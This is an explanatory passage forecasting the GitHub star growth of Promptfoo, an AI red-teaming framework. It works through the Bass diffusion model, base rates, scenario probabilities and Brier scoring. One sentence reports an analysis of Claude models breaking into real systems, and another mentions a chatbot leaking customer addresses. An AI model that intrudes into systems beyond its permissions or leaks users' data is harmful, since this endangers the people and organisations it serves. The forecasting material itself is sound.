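| 17 August 2026 | 24,300 | 40,400 | 45,500 |

Projections that assume growth by a constant amount always fall short of 45,000, while those that assume a constant percentage always pass it, sometimes barely. The April count is inferred from beam's figures, but it is consistent with the 21,151 that *OpenAI Acquires PromptFoo* (2026) gives for 10 May. *Tooling for Attacking AI*, a catalogue of testing tools, gives only a rounded figure of 20,000 for April. If that figure is dated to 10 April, the projection is about 40,700 with constant-amount growth and 48,600 with constant-percentage growth.

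The 77,500 is the least believable figure in the table, because it depends on Promptfoo continuing to have bursts like the one in March. Steady addition looks more dependable, though its results agree partly by luck, because the slow year before the purchase and the burst after it average out to about the present rate.

We can test both methods on known counts. Extending the 22 May to 17 August trend to 9 November gives about 27,200 stars by addition and 27,600 by percentage. The actual count was 26,998, so both forecasts were too high, but addition was closer.

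### S-shaped growth and the Bass model

Neither method can hold indefinitely, because a product eventually runs out of new users. Many products spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly while few people know about them, then quickly as users tell others, then slowly again when most of the likely users have joined. Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published the best-known model of this process in 1969:

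d*F*/d*t* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*).

*F* is the share of all eventual adopters who have adopted by time *t*, d*F*/d*t* is how fast that share is growing, and 1 − *F* is the share who have yet to adopt. The coefficient of innovation, *p*, is the rate at which the remaining people adopt without influence from earlier adopters, for instance because of advertising or a news story. The coefficient of imitation, *q*, measures how strongly earlier adopters influence the rest. If *p* is 0.02 a year and *q* is 0.52, the remaining people adopt at 2% a year at the start. Once half have adopted, the other half adopt at 28% a year.

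A forecaster sees the number of adopters, *N*, and not the share. If *M* is the number who will eventually adopt, then *N* = *MF* and the model becomes

d*N*/d*t* = *pM* + (*q* − *p*)*N* − (*q*/*M*)*N*².

Early on, *N* is small compared with *M*, so the last term is close to zero. We can therefore estimate *pM* and *q* − *p* from early data, but not *M* itself, because *M* appears separately only in the last term, which is too small to measure.

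Suppose two frameworks each start by gaining 100 organisations a year, and *q* − *p* is 0.5 for both. One will eventually have 5,000 users and the other 50,000. The model gives these numbers of organisations:

| Time since launch | Final level 5,000 (*p* = 0.02, *q* = 0.52) | Final level 50,000 (*p* = 0.002, *q* = 0.502) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 129 | 130 |
| 2 years | 336 | 343 |
| 3 years | 653 | 692 |
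| 10 years | 4,454 | 18,925 |

After three years, use of the two frameworks differs by only 6%, although one will eventually be ten times as widely used as the other. Real data are far too imprecise to show a difference that small. Promptfoo's founders, for example, have given conflicting counts of its corporate users.

The final level becomes easier to estimate once the number of new adopters per year has peaked, because in the model this happens when just under half of the eventual adopters have joined. Promptfoo's daily gain in stars peaked in March 2026, but a news story caused that peak, so doubling the March count would not give a sensible ceiling. The model also assumes that nobody leaves, which is roughly true of stars, but organisations do abandon tools.

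### Base rates

The ideal base rate for this question would be the share of projects with about 27,000 stars whose star count grew by two thirds within 14 months. GitHub's public records contain the data to calculate it, but nobody seems to have published the figure.

Similar tools offer a rough substitute. *Tooling for Attacking AI* listed rounded star counts in April. By 9 November, garak's count had risen by about 31%, PyRIT's by 29% and DeepTeam's by 93%. Promptfoo's had risen by 28% since 22 April. To reach the threshold, it would now have to rise by 67% in about twice that time, and two successive rises of 30% would give a total rise of 69%. The comparison therefore suggests that Promptfoo will end up very close to the threshold if percentage growth doesn't slow.

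The history of fuzz testing suggests that growth in the use of red-teaming frameworks will slow. Fuzz testing feeds a program many random or altered inputs to make it crash, much as a red-teaming framework feeds an AI system many prompts to make it fail. Barton Miller set it as a class project at the University of Wisconsin in 1988. In December 2016, Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. By Google's count, the service covered 47 projects in May 2017, 250 in January 2020, 500 in June 2021 and 1,000 in August 2023. The number of projects grew by about 87% a year in the first interval, 63% in the second and 38% in the third.

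Promptfoo must grow by 56% a year to reach 45,000, and it has grown at an annual rate of 57% since 22 April. If its growth slowed even slightly, as OSS-Fuzz's did, it would fall short.

Fuzz testing is only one precedent, and using it biases the forecast upward because it succeeded. Even so, its history shows that adoption, as opposed to GitHub stars, can be slow. Fuzz testing was cheap and found real faults from the start, but it took 28 years to get from a class project to a free service running around the clock. Google paid for that service's computing and accepted only projects it considered important. Red-teaming frameworks are spreading faster, since garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo all appeared within about a year of one another and were free from the start.

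### What could break the trend

A purchase has already broken it once. Promptfoo's code has been on GitHub since 28 April 2023, and in those 3.6 years only the burst of March 2026 clearly brought in more than 5,000 stars. If such bursts came at random at that rate, the chance of at least one between 5 December 2026 and the deadline, 1.07 years later, would be

1 − e^(−1.07/3.6) ≈ 26%.

That is probably too high, because OpenAI can't buy Promptfoo again, and a resale would be surprising so soon.

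A major incident might also send developers looking for a testing tool, but only if ordinary companies could imagine it happening to them, as they could with a shop's chatbot leaking thousands of addresses. Promptfoo's weekly gains stayed between about 190 and 250 in September 2026, the month Anthropic published its analysis of how Claude models had broken into real systems.

A new rule would probably increase adoption more than stars. Employees who run a scan because the law requires it have little reason to star the tool, and their employer may prefer a commercial product with a support contract. A rule first proposed in 2027 would also be unlikely to apply before the end of that year.

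Building a tool into an AI company's own platform could push its GitHub stars and its adoption in opposite directions. OpenAI plans to build automated red-teaming into Frontier, whose customers could then test their agents every day without visiting Promptfoo's GitHub page. Signal & Seam warns that companies that buy open-source projects often keep the name but quietly change the incentives behind development. If OpenAI put its effort into Frontier, fewer people might discover the free version of Promptfoo.

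OpenAI has sent developers towards Promptfoo by closing its Evals service. Promptfoo gained stars faster in late October, just before Evals became read-only on 31 October, and some of the new stars may have come from developers who were switching. If so, the gains could fade once those developers have moved.

### Turning the disagreement into a probability

The forecast depends on whether Promptfoo will average more than 43.2 new stars a day. A forecaster can split the future into three cases, then estimate how likely each case is and how likely Promptfoo is to reach 45,000 stars in it.

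In the ordinary case, where nothing dramatic happens, a reasonable central estimate for Promptfoo is 38 new stars a day. This is the midpoint between its gains of about 33 a day over the summer and autumn and about 43 a day from 19 October to 4 November. Averages over ordinary periods have ranged from nine to 43 a day, so the estimate needs a wide margin. A bell curve centred on 38 with a standard deviation of 12 puts about two thirds of outcomes between 26 and 50 a day. The required rate of 43.2 a day is (43.2 − 38)/12 ≈ 0.43 standard deviations above the centre, so the chance of exceeding it is about 33%.

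In another case, a burst brings in at least 5,000 stars. The probability of this case is 15%, lowered from the simple calculation's 26% because the last burst had an unusual cause. Promptfoo would then need at most 31 stars a day from ordinary growth, so the chance of success is about 80%.

In the remaining case, interest moves elsewhere, perhaps because OpenAI launches a successor in a new repository. A 20% chance seems fair for this case, because Promptfoo changed owners nine months ago and its field moves fast. If it happens, Promptfoo would have perhaps a 5% chance of reaching 45,000.

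| Case | Chance of the case | Chance of 45,000 stars in that case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 65% | 33% | 21.5% |
| A burst of at least 5,000 stars | 15% | 80% | 12.0% |
| Interest moves elsewhere | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 34.5% |

The forecast is therefore about 35%. It is less precise than the arithmetic makes it look, because every number in the two middle columns involves judgement, but a reader who disagrees can at least identify which numbers they would change. Lowering the central estimate for ordinary growth from 38 stars a day to 33 would reduce the forecast to 26%, and raising it to 43 would increase the forecast to 45%.

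The forecast should also change as new star counts come in. At 33 stars a day, Promptfoo would have about 34,700 on 1 July 2027 and would need 56 a day for the rest of the year. A forecaster who saw that count should lower the probability well below 35%, unless Promptfoo had recently been gaining stars much faster than 33 a day.

### The Brier score

Once the answer is known, the Brier score measures how far the forecast was from it. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the usual version is

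(*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. The 35% forecast for Promptfoo will score about 0.12 if the stars fall short and 0.42 if they reach 45,000.

The squares make honesty the best policy. Suppose a forecaster really believes the chance is *b* but reports *f*. The score they should expect is

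*b*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *b*)*f*² = (*f* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

Only the first term on the right depends on what the forecaster reports, and it is zero when *f* = *b*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 35% but reports 0% to sound decisive worsens their expected score from about 0.23 to 0.35.

A single question is still a poor test. Suppose the true chance is 35%, and one forecaster says 35% while a rival says 60%. The rival will still get the better score if Promptfoo reaches 45,000, which has a 35% chance of happening. The better forecaster should score better over many questions, but it can take a lot of them to show the difference reliably. If every question were like this one, with the same two forecasts and independent outcomes, the expected gap in average scores would be 0.0625. The gap on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.24, so it would take about 58 questions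 for the expected gap to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If the rival had forecast 45%, it would take about 360.

Nobody could write 58 independent questions about red-teaming frameworks. The GitHub star counts of Promptfoo, garak and PyRIT tend to rise together when AI security is in the news, so three questions about them provide little more evidence of a forecaster's skill than one. The forecaster's record on other subjects is probably a better guide than their score on these questions. One useful check on that record is calibration: about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gave a 70% chance happened.

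### Have forecasters expected too little?

The record of AI forecasts is a reason to go higher than 35%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everybody had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, were furthest off. AI experts were closer but still underestimated the pace, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

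Most of these predictions were about what AI can do, but some were about its use. Most forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Todd's forecast for AI revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may prove too high.

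Some forecasters have expected too much progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario, *AI 2027*, which describes a very rapid rise to superintelligence. On measurable predictions, they found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July 2026. Todd puts it at 70–90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. Forecasters have usually expected too little, but they can't correct for this by simply choosing the most dramatic prediction available.

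Todd explains that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Those forecasts were mistaken because the new trend held. The estimate of 38 stars a day for Promptfoo is also a midpoint, between 33 and 43, and applying Todd's lesson would mean using 43 and forecasting 45%. But the acceleration he described had been under way since 2024, while Promptfoo's had lasted less than three weeks and could plausibly be a temporary effect of the closure of Evals. Staying near 35% therefore seems reasonable, but the forecast should rise quickly if the gains continue.

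Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason for caution about adoption. They expect AI to transform society, but they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology and that this will set the pace of the transformation. The piece announces a research organisation, so it states their position without testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued it at length in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

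The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September, almost three times as much. The share of work tasks done with AI was about 1.4 times the usual forecast, but still under 6% about three years after ChatGPT's launch. Two measures aren't enough to settle the matter, but they fit what one would expect if AI's abilities grew much faster than forecasters thought and organisations were slow to use them.

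One person can star Promptfoo in a second, without approval. Routine use requires much more from an organisation. At the online shop, someone has to write the tests, pay for the models that run them, read the failures and have the authority to delay a release. Kapoor and colleagues' argument applies to each of these steps, and a better attacker model does not by itself make any of them quicker. Todd's findings are therefore a better reason to raise a forecast of stars than a forecast of adoption.

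Better AI could still remove some of the obstacles, such as the lack of expertise that many executives reported in Pentera's survey. But an agent can't decide whether the shop should delay a release, and it can't stop managers from cancelling tests because they dislike the results.

A repeated survey of ordinary companies would show which influence is stronger. If organisations determined the pace of adoption, stars and downloads would keep rising through 2027 while the share of companies that test their assistants every month barely changed. If adoption followed the pattern Todd found, that share would exceed most forecasts as well.
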